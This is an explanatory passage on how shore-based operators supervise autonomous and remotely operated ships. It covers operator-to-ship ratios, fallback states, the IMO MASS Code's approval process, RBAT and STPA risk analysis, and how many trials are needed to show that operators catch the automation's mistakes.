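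Practice only maintains a skill that someone already has, and Carey worried that fewer people would go to sea to learn it. Porathe recalls that in the early age of steam, cadets still needed time on ocean-going sailing ships to qualify as masters, though these ships were becoming scarce. The Finnish shipowner Gustav Eriksson built a business on this requirement, manning the last big sailing ships on the wheat route from Australia largely with apprentices who paid for their places. Porathe thinks something similar could happen again if crewed ships become rare.

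## How many ships can one operator supervise, and what happens when help comes too late?

Moving the watch ashore saves little if every ship still needs its own watchkeeper. SINTEF expects the savings to come from having one bridge crew oversee several vessels, which would also ease the shortage of seafarers. But while an operator attends to one ship, the others have to wait, so the number of ships one person can supervise depends partly on how long each ship can stay safe without attention.

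### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of similar robots that one person can operate effectively. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. Fan-out depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator needs to deal with it.

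Suppose an operator finishes with one ship and leaves it alone. The ship will run acceptably for NT minutes, and in that time the operator can deal with NT / IT other ships, one after another, before returning. Counting the first ship as well gives

number of ships = NT / IT + 1

If each ship can go 19 minutes without attention and then needs one minute of it, one operator can supervise 19 / 1 + 1 = 20 ships.

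The result depends heavily on what counts as interaction time. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising fleets of drones, included the time a pilot needed to regain awareness of a drone. Pilots spent about 33 seconds on taking manual control and another five on regaining awareness. A remote operator may need minutes to understand a ship's surroundings. If the one-minute job takes three more minutes of preparation, the interaction time is four minutes and the formula gives 19 / 4 + 1 = 5.75, so the operator can supervise five ships instead of 20.

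Early experiments also found fairly low limits. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes one in which people directed simulated robots in a search task. Adding robots brought diminishing returns beyond about eight, though the experimenters suspected that this number depended strongly on the task. A search robot that waits too long for instructions wastes time, but a ship may run aground, so the minimum standard for supervising ships has to be a level of safety.

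The MUNIN project envisaged one operator monitoring six ships on the open ocean. Porathe, who took part, explains that the number would fall in complex waters, probably to one during mooring. According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), the operator would spend about ten minutes on each ship every hour. Each ship would then go 50 minutes between inspections, travelling ten nautical miles at 12 knots. The formula gives 50 / 10 + 1 = 6 ships, which fills the whole hour and leaves no time for an incident.

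### Why an average misleads

In the example with 20 ships, each ship needs attention for one minute in every 20. Together they need 100% of the operator's time, so the operator can keep up only if no two ships need attention at the same time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would occupy between 8.5% and 31% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but it also warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits.

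If each of n ships independently needs attention for a share p of the time, the share of the time when two or more need it at once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The two subtracted terms are the chance that no ship needs attention and the chance that exactly one does. The results below use a p of 5%.

| Ships | Share of the time when two or more need attention | In an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
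| 3 | 0.7% | About 3 minutes |
| 6 | 3.3% | About 16 minutes |
| 20 | 26% | About 2 hours |

Doubling the fleet from three ships to six more than quadruples the overlap, because the number of pairs of ships that can need the operator at the same time rises from three to 15.

These figures assume that a second operator deals with any problem that arises while the first is busy. If there is only one operator, ships have to queue. If problems arise at random and take a minute on average to resolve, with some taking much longer than others, a ship would wait about 18 seconds on average in a fleet of six and about three minutes in a fleet of 20.

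However, ships' problems are not independent, because one storm can trouble every ship in the North Sea and one satellite fault can disconnect a whole fleet. Suppose six ships share a storm 2% of the time, and each needs attention half the time during the storm and 5% of the time overall. Four or more ships would then need attention at once for about 60 hours a year, compared with about 45 minutes if their problems were independent. The operator's average workload is the same in both cases, so an owner who reported only the average would miss this 80-fold difference.

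### What the MASS Code says about several ships

The Code that IMO adopted does not limit how many ships one operator may supervise or one master may command.

Under its main safeguard, in paragraph 5.9.4, a remote operations centre that operates several ships should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each one, and a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every flag State that issued one of the documents should approve the plan. Without a shared plan, three flag States could each count the same operator as the watchkeeper for a different ship, and all three ships would look properly staffed.

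Under paragraph 6.4.2, if an owner adds a second ship to a centre approved for one, it may be necessary to review the assumptions behind that approval. "May" is rather weak, because with a second ship the operator has to divide their attention for the first time.

Under paragraph 13.4.2, a workstation that shows alerts from several ships should group them by ship, and the operator should be able to pass the alerts for chosen ships to another workstation. Grouping may reduce what Man and Persson call "carryover effects", in which an operator mistakes information about one ship for information about another. Paragraph 13.4.4 classifies abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship as alarms. A weak satellite signal on one ship might merit only a caution, but the same fault on two ships may be the start of a failure across the fleet.

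In an emergency, "dedicated human operators", including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. Somebody else then has to supervise the rest of the fleet. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remotely operated road vehicles, repeats a question from earlier researchers about how many extra operators the other N − 1 vehicles need when one of N needs a takeover. SINTEF describes an arrangement in which another shore crew takes over responsibility if several ships have trouble at once. That works if the other crew is free, which is least likely when a storm affects its own ships too.

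Paragraph 5.9.6 gives a flag State grounds to ask about this, since decisions on safe manning should consider degraded states, fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. An owner therefore cannot justify a ratio of ships to operators by showing only that it works in normal operation.

### What experiments have found

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) compared supervising one vessel with supervising three. The 32 participants were navigators and video gamers. After monitoring a simulation for 5 or 30 minutes, each handled one incident that the automation detected and one that they had to detect themselves. They had 20 or 60 seconds to act, and only some had a decision support system.

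Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, had less time to respond, or lacked decision support. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance, and neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. The experiment is good evidence that supervising even three vessels can be harder than supervising one. But half an hour is a small part of a shift, and operators usually have more than 60 seconds to respond in open water, so the results do not establish how many ships one operator can safely supervise there.

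A student thesis at Leiden, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, split 13 participants into groups monitoring one, three or six vessels, which is too few people to settle how many vessels one operator can supervise. In December 2025, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues wrote in *Foundation models on the bridge* that they knew of no published demonstration that one operator could reliably supervise several vessels under realistic conditions. SINTEF and its partners have since demonstrated fleet management in the Oslofjord, but a single exercise can show only that such an arrangement is possible, not how often it fails.

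### The ratios that companies disclose

The clearest ratio from a working shore centre is three ships to one operator, for engineering work. According to Workboat365, Massterly received approval in July 2025 to operate one vessel from shore and in October to operate two per operator, then began a three-vessel trial in February 2026. Kongsberg Maritime, a parent company of Massterly, says a chief engineer ashore can monitor and control systems such as power management, ballast water and deck machinery on the Yara Birkeland, the Marit and the Therese.

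The bridge crews stayed aboard during the trial, so an operator who noticed an odd reading could ask someone on the ship to look. A faulty ballast pump also usually needs a less urgent response than a ferry on a collision course. The trial therefore supports having one engineer supervise three ships with crew aboard, but it provides little evidence on whether one navigator could supervise three ships without crew.

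Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, already operates several uncrewed vessels at once for coastal surveillance in the Middle East. Haagensen, one of its executives, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (2026) that "a small onshore team" oversees them, but does not say how many vessels each person supervises. Haagensen adds that owners must design recovery procedures in advance because nobody can physically intervene right away.

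Robotaxi companies report much higher ratios. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 per agent. Many of those cars are parked or charging. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If a moving car averages 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 cars are moving at a typical moment, or about 17 per agent.

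Even 17 is hard to judge without knowing how often a car asks for help and how long the answer takes. In February 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) asked seven American companies about this, among other things. None disclosed how often their assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The ratio would be the same whether Waymo's 70 agents were idle most of the time or struggling to keep up. It is also of little use to a shipowner, because the agents answer requests instead of keeping a lookout, and a stationary car can usually wait for an answer.

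### A time budget for a head-on meeting

In this illustrative example, two cargo ships approach each other head-on at 12 knots each, so the distance between them shrinks at 24 knots. One has nobody aboard. Its navigation system detects the other ship at six nautical miles, cannot resolve the encounter and alerts the operator. The last safe moment to turn is when the ships are three nautical miles apart, which leaves the operator 7.5 minutes to respond.

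The operator is busy with another ship for the first four minutes, then needs three minutes to understand the scene. That leaves half a minute to choose and order a turn. In Rødseth and colleagues' terms, the operator's maximum response time has to include the time spent on other ships, so adding a ship to the fleet can make every other ship less safe.

A small craft gives a weaker radar echo, so the system might not detect it until it is four miles away. If it too is approaching at 12 knots, the operator has only 2.5 minutes before the last safe turn, which is too little time even with nothing else to do.

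| Encounter | Minutes available | Left after understanding, if free at once | Left after understanding, if busy for four minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship detected at 6 miles | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, with own speed cut to 6 knots | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Small craft detected at 4 miles | 2.5 | Half a minute too late | 4.5 minutes too late |
| The same, with own speed cut to 6 knots | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 minutes too late |

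Slowing down helps a great deal with the other cargo ship but hardly at all with the small craft. Adding operators does not solve the problem with small craft either. The owner needs sensors that detect them from further away, or a navigation system that can avoid them without an operator's help.

Three minutes is a plausible time for understanding the scene. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. On average, the masters estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes to get there and understand the situation. Nine estimated five minutes, and the longest estimate was ten. In the example above, an operator who needed five minutes would be a minute and a half too late for the cargo ship if they dealt with another ship first. For their most stressful calls, the masters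 recalled having an average of 8.1 minutes before it was too late.

These are recollections from a small group, and they include the time to reach the bridge, so an operator already at a desk might be quicker. But the masters had an officer waiting to explain the problem, whereas an operator taking over a ship with no crew aboard has only the alarms and messages from its equipment. Of the 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 thought the same of the alarms and messages from the bridge equipment.

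### Signal delay and lost links

Signal delay is a small problem at sea compared with a busy operator. A ship at 12 knots travels about six metres in one second, so a one-second delay makes no practical difference when another ship is three miles away.

Docking is slower but leaves much less room. Suppose a ship is drifting sideways towards a quay at 0.3 metres a second and has two metres to go. If the picture takes a second to reach the operator and the command takes another second to return, the ship moves 0.6 metres, almost a third of the gap, before its thrusters react. An operator who sees no response may order more thrust, and when both commands take effect the ship swings too far the other way. A varying delay is worse because the operator cannot learn to allow for it. It is usually better for the ship to control its own thrusters while docking, with a person ready to call off the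 attempt.

Axios reports that network delays also varied among the robotaxi companies, which suggests that each decides for itself how much delay is dangerous.

Losing the link between ship and shore matters more than having a slow one. Under chapter 17 of the MASS Code, a single failure should not reduce the connection's capacity. Two satellite terminals might satisfy this for the ship, but they don't help if the only cable into the shore centre is cut. If capacity does fall, the system should send data in an order of priority that the owner has set beforehand. An override command should plainly come before video of the cargo deck. The owner should also set connectivity requirements for each phase of the voyage, monitor performance against them, and have the ship enter a fallback state when necessary.

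Under Chapter 12, which covers deliberate attacks, a separate mechanism should cut a shore centre off from the ship if someone breaks into the centre's systems. Unless people elsewhere can take control, the ship should then enter a fallback state until it has a secure connection again. This precaution is sensible, but at a centre that runs six ships it could put all six into fallback states at once.

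Under paragraph 7.9 of the Code, in the chapter on risk assessment, a ship's safety measures should take account of foreseeable events that affect several of its systems at once. An owner with a fleet should apply the same analysis to events that affect several ships at once.

### From a degraded state to a contingency plan

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship loses one of its two satellite links. If the remaining link is good enough, the ship is only in a degraded state. If that link fails too, and the operational envelope requires contact with the shore, the ship should enter a fallback state, such as lying at anchor in a nearby bay. If the anchor then drags, the fallback has failed and the owner should activate a contingency plan, which might involve sending a tug and warning the coastguard.

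The Code also requires the owner to avoid an "unsafe state", in which the ship is outside its envelope but not in a fallback state. For example, a ship is in an unsafe state if it has lost contact and continues with no plan for operating without it.

Under paragraph 8.4, a fallback state should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment while the ship returns to normal operation, and should not create an intolerable risk of its own. The owner should define in advance how the ship enters the state and recovers from it, and both entry and recovery should be testable.

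Depending on the risk assessment, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Anchoring and holding position are not independent if the anchor winch and the thrusters share a power supply, because one blackout would disable both.

The ship should also be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but it may be unable to if the fault is a lost link. The shore centre then has to treat the loss of contact as an alert, and its staff need to know from the plan what the ship is probably doing.

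### Stopping, anchoring, holding position or carrying on

The MUNIN project originally planned for a ship to stop if it lost contact with its shore centre. In a 2021 paper, Porathe argued that stopping might not always be the smartest action and that the ship should do whatever was best in the circumstances.

A ship drifts after its engines stop. Wind and current can easily carry it at two knots, so a ship that stops one nautical mile upwind of a reef might hit it in half an hour. A stopped ship also loses most of its ability to steer and becomes an obstacle in a busy shipping lane. Stopping is a good choice in open water with nothing downwind and little traffic, especially if the fault makes it dangerous to keep moving.

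Anchoring holds a ship without its engines, but the water has to be shallow enough and the seabed has to hold the anchor. There should also be no cable or pipeline underneath. The ship has to slow down first, because an anchor dropped at speed may tear away. The Viking Sky dropped both anchors after it lost power but kept drifting towards the rocks. Under paragraph 23.2.5, people ashore or the automation should be able to anchor a ship during a fallback state, but the water in the middle of an ocean is too deep for this.

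Some ships can hold position with their thrusters, even in deep water, and leave again at once. This system, called dynamic positioning, needs power and reliable position data, so a blackout can disable it and a false satellite signal can make it hold the wrong position. On an electric ship, holding position against a strong wind also uses battery charge that the ship needs to get home.

When a ship loses its link to shore, carrying on can be the safest choice. Porathe suggests that a ship in mid-ocean with no other vessels within 30 nautical miles might as well continue for a while and wait for the link to return. It can't wait indefinitely, because if another ship appears 30 nautical miles away and the two head towards each other at 12 and 20 knots, they will meet in 56 minutes. Carrying on is a poor choice if the fault that broke the link, such as a fire, also threatens the steering or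 sensors.

Porathe's other example is a ship in a crowded lane in the English Channel. The ship could check for vessels coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, and then anchor or hold position while broadcasting a recorded warning by radio and displaying the appropriate signals. To do this, it has to find a gap in the traffic, follow COLREG and choose a suitable place to wait, with nobody ashore able to help. An owner therefore can't treat the fallback state as a simple backup for a navigation system that might fail, because the fallback may need much of that system to work.

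The best fallback can also change within minutes as a ship leaves deep water or the wind turns. An owner could divide the route into sections and assign a fallback to each, and the master could check these when approving the voyage plan. The ship would still need to detect if the assigned fallback had become unsafe, for example because fishing boats had filled the bay where it was due to anchor.

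### What a fallback state leaves for the operator

A good fallback state gives the operator more time. If the ship in the head-on example could turn to starboard early and then wait safely in clear water for half an hour, an operator who was busy for four minutes and needed three more to understand the situation would have 23 minutes to spare instead of half a minute.

Christensen and colleagues built a system to give operators more time in this way. When something unusual appears, an AI model that interprets camera images either holds the vessel's position or chooses one short manoeuvre from a set that keeps it on the water and clear of obstacles, until an operator takes over. The system can respond to the meaning of a scene, such as a flag that warns of divers or a vessel on fire, which ordinary collision-avoidance software treats only as shapes to steer round. In tests on 40 harbour scenes,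 models that answered in under ten seconds retained most of the scene understanding of slower ones, and the system kept further away from fires than simple geometric rules did. A live run in a harbour covered the sequence from alert to human takeover. The tests involved one vessel at a time, though the researchers see the system as a step towards supervising several.

Fallback states also postpone some of the operator's work, because somebody still has to find out what went wrong and bring the ship back to normal operation. If a link failure puts six ships into fallback states and they all reconnect together, an operator who needs three minutes to understand each ship will not turn to the last one for 15 minutes. Every fallback state therefore has to stay safe through both the outage and the wait for the operator.

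If a ship's software misidentifies a ferry as a moored barge, the ship will not enter a fallback state. Under the MUNIN arrangement, an operator supervises six ships and looks at each for ten minutes an hour. Suppose this error occurs on one of them 7.5 minutes before its last chance to turn safely. The operator needs three of those minutes to understand the scene, so they must already be looking at that ship or switch to it within 4.5 minutes. The chance of that is 14.5 in 60, or about one in four, even if the operator never overlooks anything on the screen.

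Good fallback states can let one person answer calls from many more ships, but they do not let that person watch more ships. A flag State could reasonably set separate limits for answering calls and keeping watch. It might let one engineer answer machinery alarms from a dozen ships with reliable fallbacks, but require a separate lookout for each ship wherever small craft are common.

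## How does an owner show that supervision is good enough?

An owner who wants to move a watch ashore must persuade the flag State that the operators there will catch the machine's dangerous mistakes. The MASS Code sets out an approval process, with documents, tests and certificates, but leaves the owner and the flag State to agree how well the operators must perform.

Suppose an owner wants to run an uncrewed cargo ship along a fjord, with a master and remote operators ashore. The navigation system detects ferries well but sometimes misses small wooden boats.

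### From a concept to a test plan

The text that IMO adopted sets out five steps, which may overlap: developing a preliminary design, getting it approved, testing, final approval and operation. The owner begins with the concept of operations, early design documents and a rough risk assessment that identifies the most dangerous functions. The owner also drafts an "approval basis", which records the requirements the ship will have to meet and changes as the design develops.

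The general standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". For detecting small boats, this could mean keeping as good a lookout as an officer on the bridge of a similar ship. But accident reports do not show how many small boats officers overlook without hitting them. The owner may therefore have to give a conventional bridge crew the same tests as the remote operators to get a figure for comparison.

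For approval of the preliminary design, the owner adds a full risk assessment, an analysis of where the ship departs from existing rules, and a task allocation summary. The summary describes how people and machines divide the work in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. For small boats in the fjord, it might include these entries:

| Situation | Navigation system | Operator ashore |
|---|---|---|
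| Normal: clear weather | Detects boats and steers round them | Watches the thermal camera and radar for boats that the system has missed |
| Abnormal: fog blinds the cameras | Slows the ship and sounds the fog signal | Searches the radar picture and decides whether to continue |
| Emergency: the ship has hit a boat | Holds position clear of people in the water | Calls the rescue services and helps to direct them |

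Under annex 1 of the Code, the summary should make it possible to evaluate the operators' expected workload and the support they get in understanding the situation. If 60 small boats come within range each hour on a summer evening and each takes 20 seconds to check, the checks in the first row alone take 20 minutes of every hour. An entry such as "operator monitors navigation" would not show this workload.

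The owner also submits a verification and validation plan. Verification checks that the systems meet their technical requirements, and validation checks that they work safely in real operation. Under paragraph 7.10, the plan should test how well the safeguards in the risk assessment work. If the owner lists the operator as a safeguard, the plan therefore has to test the operator too, which is the Code's main protection against an owner who just assumes that someone will notice the boat.

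### How RBAT counts the operator

The Code lists several methods an owner might use to assess risk, including the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) and STPA. EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, commissioned RBAT from DNV to help national authorities analyse and approve early designs.

In *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2024) describe how an analyst takes one task at a time and asks how it could go wrong. In the fjord, the task is detecting objects, and the unsafe condition is that the system misses a boat. An accident can follow only if a boat is in the ship's path, so the analyst estimates how often that happens. The analyst then ranks the severity of the worst outcome. In one of the method's examples, a speed limit makes a collision between ships less severe, but hitting a small craft stays in the highest category,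 "catastrophic", because it could still kill several people.

The level of risk also depends on the safeguards. If the navigation system has built-in fault checks, RBAT rates its protection as "moderate" at most. Each effective, independent safeguard raises the rating by one level. The levels above moderate are medium, high, very high and extremely high.

The owner might propose three safeguards against a missed boat:

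- A separate radar alarm stops the ship if anything comes within half a mile.
- The operator sees the boat on a thermal camera and turns the ship.
- The operator hears the radar alarm and turns the ship.

If all three safeguards counted, the rating would be very high. But when an operator takes part in several safeguards, RBAT allows credit only once for each independent way of detecting the danger. The automatic stop and the operator's response to the alarm depend on the same radar, so they count as one. The camera counts separately only if the operator can still see the boat on it despite whatever made the system miss it.

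A safeguard also has to work whatever caused the unsafe condition. A low wooden boat may reflect too little for any radar to detect it, in which case the radar alarm gets no credit. The only remaining safeguard is then the operator watching the camera, and the rating is medium.

Even this credit depends on whether the operator's job is active or passive supervision. In RBAT, an active supervisor monitors the system continuously, while a passive supervisor is available to respond to an alarm. A passive supervisor adds nothing when every automatic system has missed a boat, because no alarm sounds. An owner who claims active supervision has to write it into job descriptions and procedures. The owner may also lose the credit if a second ship needs the operator's close attention at the same time.

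The analyst then asks whether the operator can perceive the situation, understand it, predict what will happen, choose a response and carry it out. Kvinnesland and colleagues list what could prevent this, such as information that is easy to miss or too little time to act. They warn against using training and procedures as an excuse for a poor design.

RBAT is good at stopping an owner from counting the same operator's supervision twice, but weaker at establishing how well that operator supervises. A safeguard either qualifies or does not, and in principle it qualifies when the analysts are confident that it meets the criteria. An operator who would notice 99% of the boats the automation misses raises the rating by one level, and so would one who notices 60% if the analysts were confident enough.

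Kvinnesland and colleagues took the one-level step from IEC 61511, a safety standard for industrial plants in which each level differs from the next by a factor of ten. If each level here also represents a factor of ten, crediting the operator with one level assumes that they catch at least nine in ten of the boats the automation misses. Under RBAT, recorded assumptions count as safety requirements, so the owner should record this one and test it.

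### How STPA looks for unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). An analyst using STPA treats the ship and its shore centre as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and looks for commands that could lead to an accident even if no component has failed. The analyst does not count safeguards.

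The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is the death of someone in the boat, and the hazard is that the ship comes too close to the boat to avoid hitting it. The analyst then draws the control structure. The navigation system commands the rudder and engines, and the operator can override it based on what the screens show.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For each unsafe command, the analyst works out why a controller might act that way. The results for the operator's override might look like this:

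| Unsafe action | Possible reason | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The operator does not override when the system has missed a boat | The screen shows only objects that the system has recognised | Show the unprocessed radar and camera pictures as well |
| The operator overrides a good turn and steers towards the boat | The operator does not know that the system has planned a turn | Show the planned turn |
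| The operator overrides too late | The operator was dealing with an engine alarm | Send engine alarms to a colleague where small boats are common |
| The operator hands back control before the ship has passed the boat | The operator assumes that the system has now detected it | Let the operator mark the boat so that the system avoids it |

STPA therefore treats the operator as a possible cause of accidents as well as a protection against them. An analyst who only counted safeguards could overlook the second and fourth rows. But STPA gives no probability for any row, so the owner still does not know whether operators hand back control too early once in ten encounters or once in 10,000. An owner could use STPA to decide what to test, and RBAT to check which safeguards deserve separate credit.

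### What to measure

Existing law gives owners limited help in deciding how good supervision must be. In *Evaluating the existing watchkeeping regulations as a baseline for developing functional requirements*, Kjeldstad, Kufoalor and colleagues (2023) compared Norway's watchkeeping regulation with industry guidelines and research on uncrewed ships. The regulation covered all the lookout and navigation tasks they found in the other sources. But it did not always make clear how well someone had to perform a task, which an engineer needs to know when replacing a person's eyes with a camera.

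One proposal is to base the minimum range of a ship's cameras on Rule 22 of COLREG, which sets the distances at which ships' lights must be visible. For a boat under 12 metres, the sidelights must be visible from one nautical mile. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers that distance in five minutes, so a camera that just meets this standard gives the system and the operator at most five minutes to avoid a stationary boat. The standard does not help with a rowing boat, which may carry only a torch.

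No similar figure exists for the operator, but the four questions in RBAT suggest what an owner could measure:

- **Hazards noticed:** the share of boats missed by the system that the operator reports while there is still time to avoid them.
- **Time to a correct picture:** how long the operator takes to say correctly where the boat is, where it is going and what the ship is about to do.
- **Correct interventions:** the share of the operator's manoeuvres that avoid the boat without creating another danger.
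- **Unneeded interventions:** how often the operator takes over when the system was handling the situation safely.

The pass mark should apply to the whole sequence, from noticing a boat to avoiding it. An operator who notices 95% of the boats the automation misses in time, and handles 95% of those correctly, avoids only about 90% of them. For response times, the slowest results matter more than the average. An operator who averages two minutes can still take six minutes one time in ten, and so miss a five-minute deadline.

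Unneeded interventions need a separate limit, because an operator could avoid every boat by turning away from anything that might be one. To measure these interventions, the owner has to include long stretches in which nothing is wrong. Together, these results would provide figures for the earlier comparison between the accidents that supervision prevents and those it causes.

### How many trials are enough?

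Suppose the owner wants to show that operators avoid at least 95% of the boats the system misses. If their true success rate is p, the chance that they succeed in all of n independent trials is pⁿ. To support a rate of p with 95% confidence, the owner needs enough trials that

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 0.95, the smallest such number is 59. If the operators' true rate were below 95%, they would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. For a rate of 99%, the number rises to 299. An owner who allows for a failure or two needs more trials:

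| Success rate to support | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The first row matches the assumption behind one level of credit in RBAT, so 29 successful trials would be a reasonable minimum for an owner who claims that credit.

Good operators can fail a test that allows no failures. A team that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. The owner might be tempted to repeat the test until the team passes, but repetition makes it easier for a weaker team to pass by chance. A team with a true success rate of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt and a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten. The owner and the flag State should therefore set the number of trials and permitted failures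 beforehand, and the owner should report every attempt.

The trials also have to be independent. Repeated trials with the same operator are not, because a careful operator will tend to do well in all of them. If six operators each handle ten encounters, and the correlation between one operator's results is 0.2, the 60 trials carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. With no failures, they would support a success rate of about 87% instead of 95%. Using more operators, with fewer trials each, would help.

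### Why simulator trials fall short

A simulator is the only place where an operator can safely fail to notice a boat 59 times. But if a missed boat appears every ten minutes, operators know to look for one, and earlier research suggests that people watch less well when signals are rare.

Suppose the real system misses a boat on a collision course once every 1,000 hours. Waiting for 59 such misses would take about 59,000 hours, or almost seven years of continuous watching. If the owner instead arranged one missed boat in each eight-hour shift, the 59 trials would take 59 shifts. That is practical, but missed boats would occur 125 times as often as in the fjord, so the result would probably be too favourable.

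An owner could narrow the gap by testing operators on ordinary watches without warning them. Airport X-ray machines test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons among the real bags. A shore centre could occasionally remove the system's label from a real boat that the system has detected, and record whether the operator notices. The ship would still avoid the boat by itself. The display would have to restore the label at once if the operator began to steer, so that the test did not cause an accident.

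A simulator also contains only the problems that somebody has thought to include. Kongsberg Maritime, which designed the uncrewed Norwegian survey vessel Reach Remote 1, says the crew ashore sometimes had trouble connecting to it because seagulls were nesting on its satellite antennas. Kvinnesland and colleagues make the general point that software has too many possible combinations of inputs to test them all, so tests can usually reveal dangerous conditions but not prove that there are none.

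The Code recommends simulation or model tests before a full-scale test of the ship, but simulation should not replace full-scale testing. In the fjord, the owner could send out a real wooden boat in sunshine, in rain and at dusk, and compare how soon operators see it on the real camera and in the simulator. Even a few dozen runs would show whether the simulated picture was too clear.

### Provisional and final certificates

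The ship needs permission to sail before it can finish these tests. The flag State may issue provisional certificates for the ship and the shore centre once the owner has tested the individual systems and the flag State has accepted any simulation results. They are valid only for a stated period and area. Extra safeguards should apply during the tests, such as operating the ship in a different mode from the final one. On the fjord, the owner might keep a crew aboard or have a support boat follow the ship.

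After the full-scale tests, the owner submits the final design documents and reports, linking each result to the relevant item in the plan. A surveyor then inspects and tests the ship, the shore centre and the connection between them. If the results are satisfactory, the ship receives a MASS Safety Certificate and the centre receives a certificate for operating that ship. If the centre's certificate lapses or the flag State withdraws it, the flag State should review the ship's certificate too.

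Both the ship and the centre also need a minimum safe manning document, which sets the smallest permitted crew. It should define each person's role and whether that person works aboard or ashore, and take the task allocation summary into account. The company must keep records showing that it complies. The document should match the tests. For example, if the operators passed while working in pairs, with one watching the camera and the other handling alarms, the results do not support a document that requires only one person.

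Annual surveys follow, with extra surveys after major changes such as software updates that may affect a system's "compatibility, security and stability". That wording may not clearly cover an update that makes the software better at detecting ferries but worse at detecting wooden boats. The operators would have more mistakes to catch, even though nothing in the shore centre had changed. If an update changes the concept of operations, the owner should repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment. A cautious flag State could also require that reassessment, along with new operator trials, whenever an update changes what the system tends to miss.

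The logs could show whether operators perform as well at sea as they did in the tests. They should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operation, including the remote operators' actions and the software's decisions. Annual surveys should include inspection of operating records, as appropriate. But the minimum storage period is 30 days, so an owner who keeps data only that long can show the surveyor about a twelfth of the year. The flag State would have to require a longer period to estimate how often operators intervene and how often they need to.

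### A survey vessel with nobody aboard

Norway certified the 24-metre vessel Reach Remote 1 through a similar process before the Code took effect. It used the principles of an IMO circular on alternative designs, which the Code's approval process also follows. In *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026), Bjørg Mathisen Døving, an executive at the vessel's operator, Reach Subsea, says the company had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on crewed vessels.

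The approval came in stages. According to Marine Insight's *Reach Subsea’s USV Begins Fully Remote Operations Without Support Vessel*, the vessel worked commercially from April 2025 while people on a support vessel watched it. The Norwegian Maritime Authority required extensive reports and risk assessments before it allowed the vessel to operate without the support vessel. Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025) announced that permit in October. In February 2026, the vessel received a Cargo Ship Trading Certificate, which replaced its temporary permission.

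Reach Subsea's *Strategic inspection contract awarded with Reach Remote fully certified* (2026) describes this certificate as full flag State approval for commercial operations "in European waters". But Norway cannot authorise operations in another country's territorial waters, so Britain made its own decision, as the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) explains. The agency relied on Norway's certification and DNV's surveys instead of repeating the checks. Its account gives no figures for how often the operators notice hazards or how quickly they respond.

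The agency calls the vessel "fully autonomous", but Reach Subsea describes it as working entirely through remote operations. The difference matters if the approval is used as a precedent. Someone who is already operating a vessel is likely to be following its surroundings, so the approval is little evidence of whether an operator would notice a mistake on a ship that steers itself.

### Cargo ships that still have crews

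Approval has taken much longer for the Yara Birkeland. When the technology group Kongsberg announced the ship in 2017, it expected remote operation in 2019 and fully autonomous operation from 2020. Yara later reported that a two-year trial, meant to end in 2024 and lead to certification for autonomous operation, was still under way, and that it should be nearly complete by early 2026. People were still mooring the ship by hand. The ship's "fully autonomous" voyage in 2023 was therefore a demonstration under supervision and did not mean that the regulator had agreed to remove the crew.

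Regulators have accepted a smaller change in staffing. According to Kongsberg, the crew had fallen from five to three and would fall to two when the technician moved ashore. In 2024 Kongsberg Maritime expected full approval that year for one chief engineer ashore to cover the Yara Birkeland, the Marit and the Therese, but approval for just one ship did not come until July 2025. In June 2026 the project still needed approval to move the navigators ashore, according to SINTEF.

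Workboat365 reports that the project's coordinator, Frikk Sandvik, had expected the work to be about technology but found it harder to change procedures and build trust between the teams at sea and ashore. This is another reason to test the people together with the equipment.

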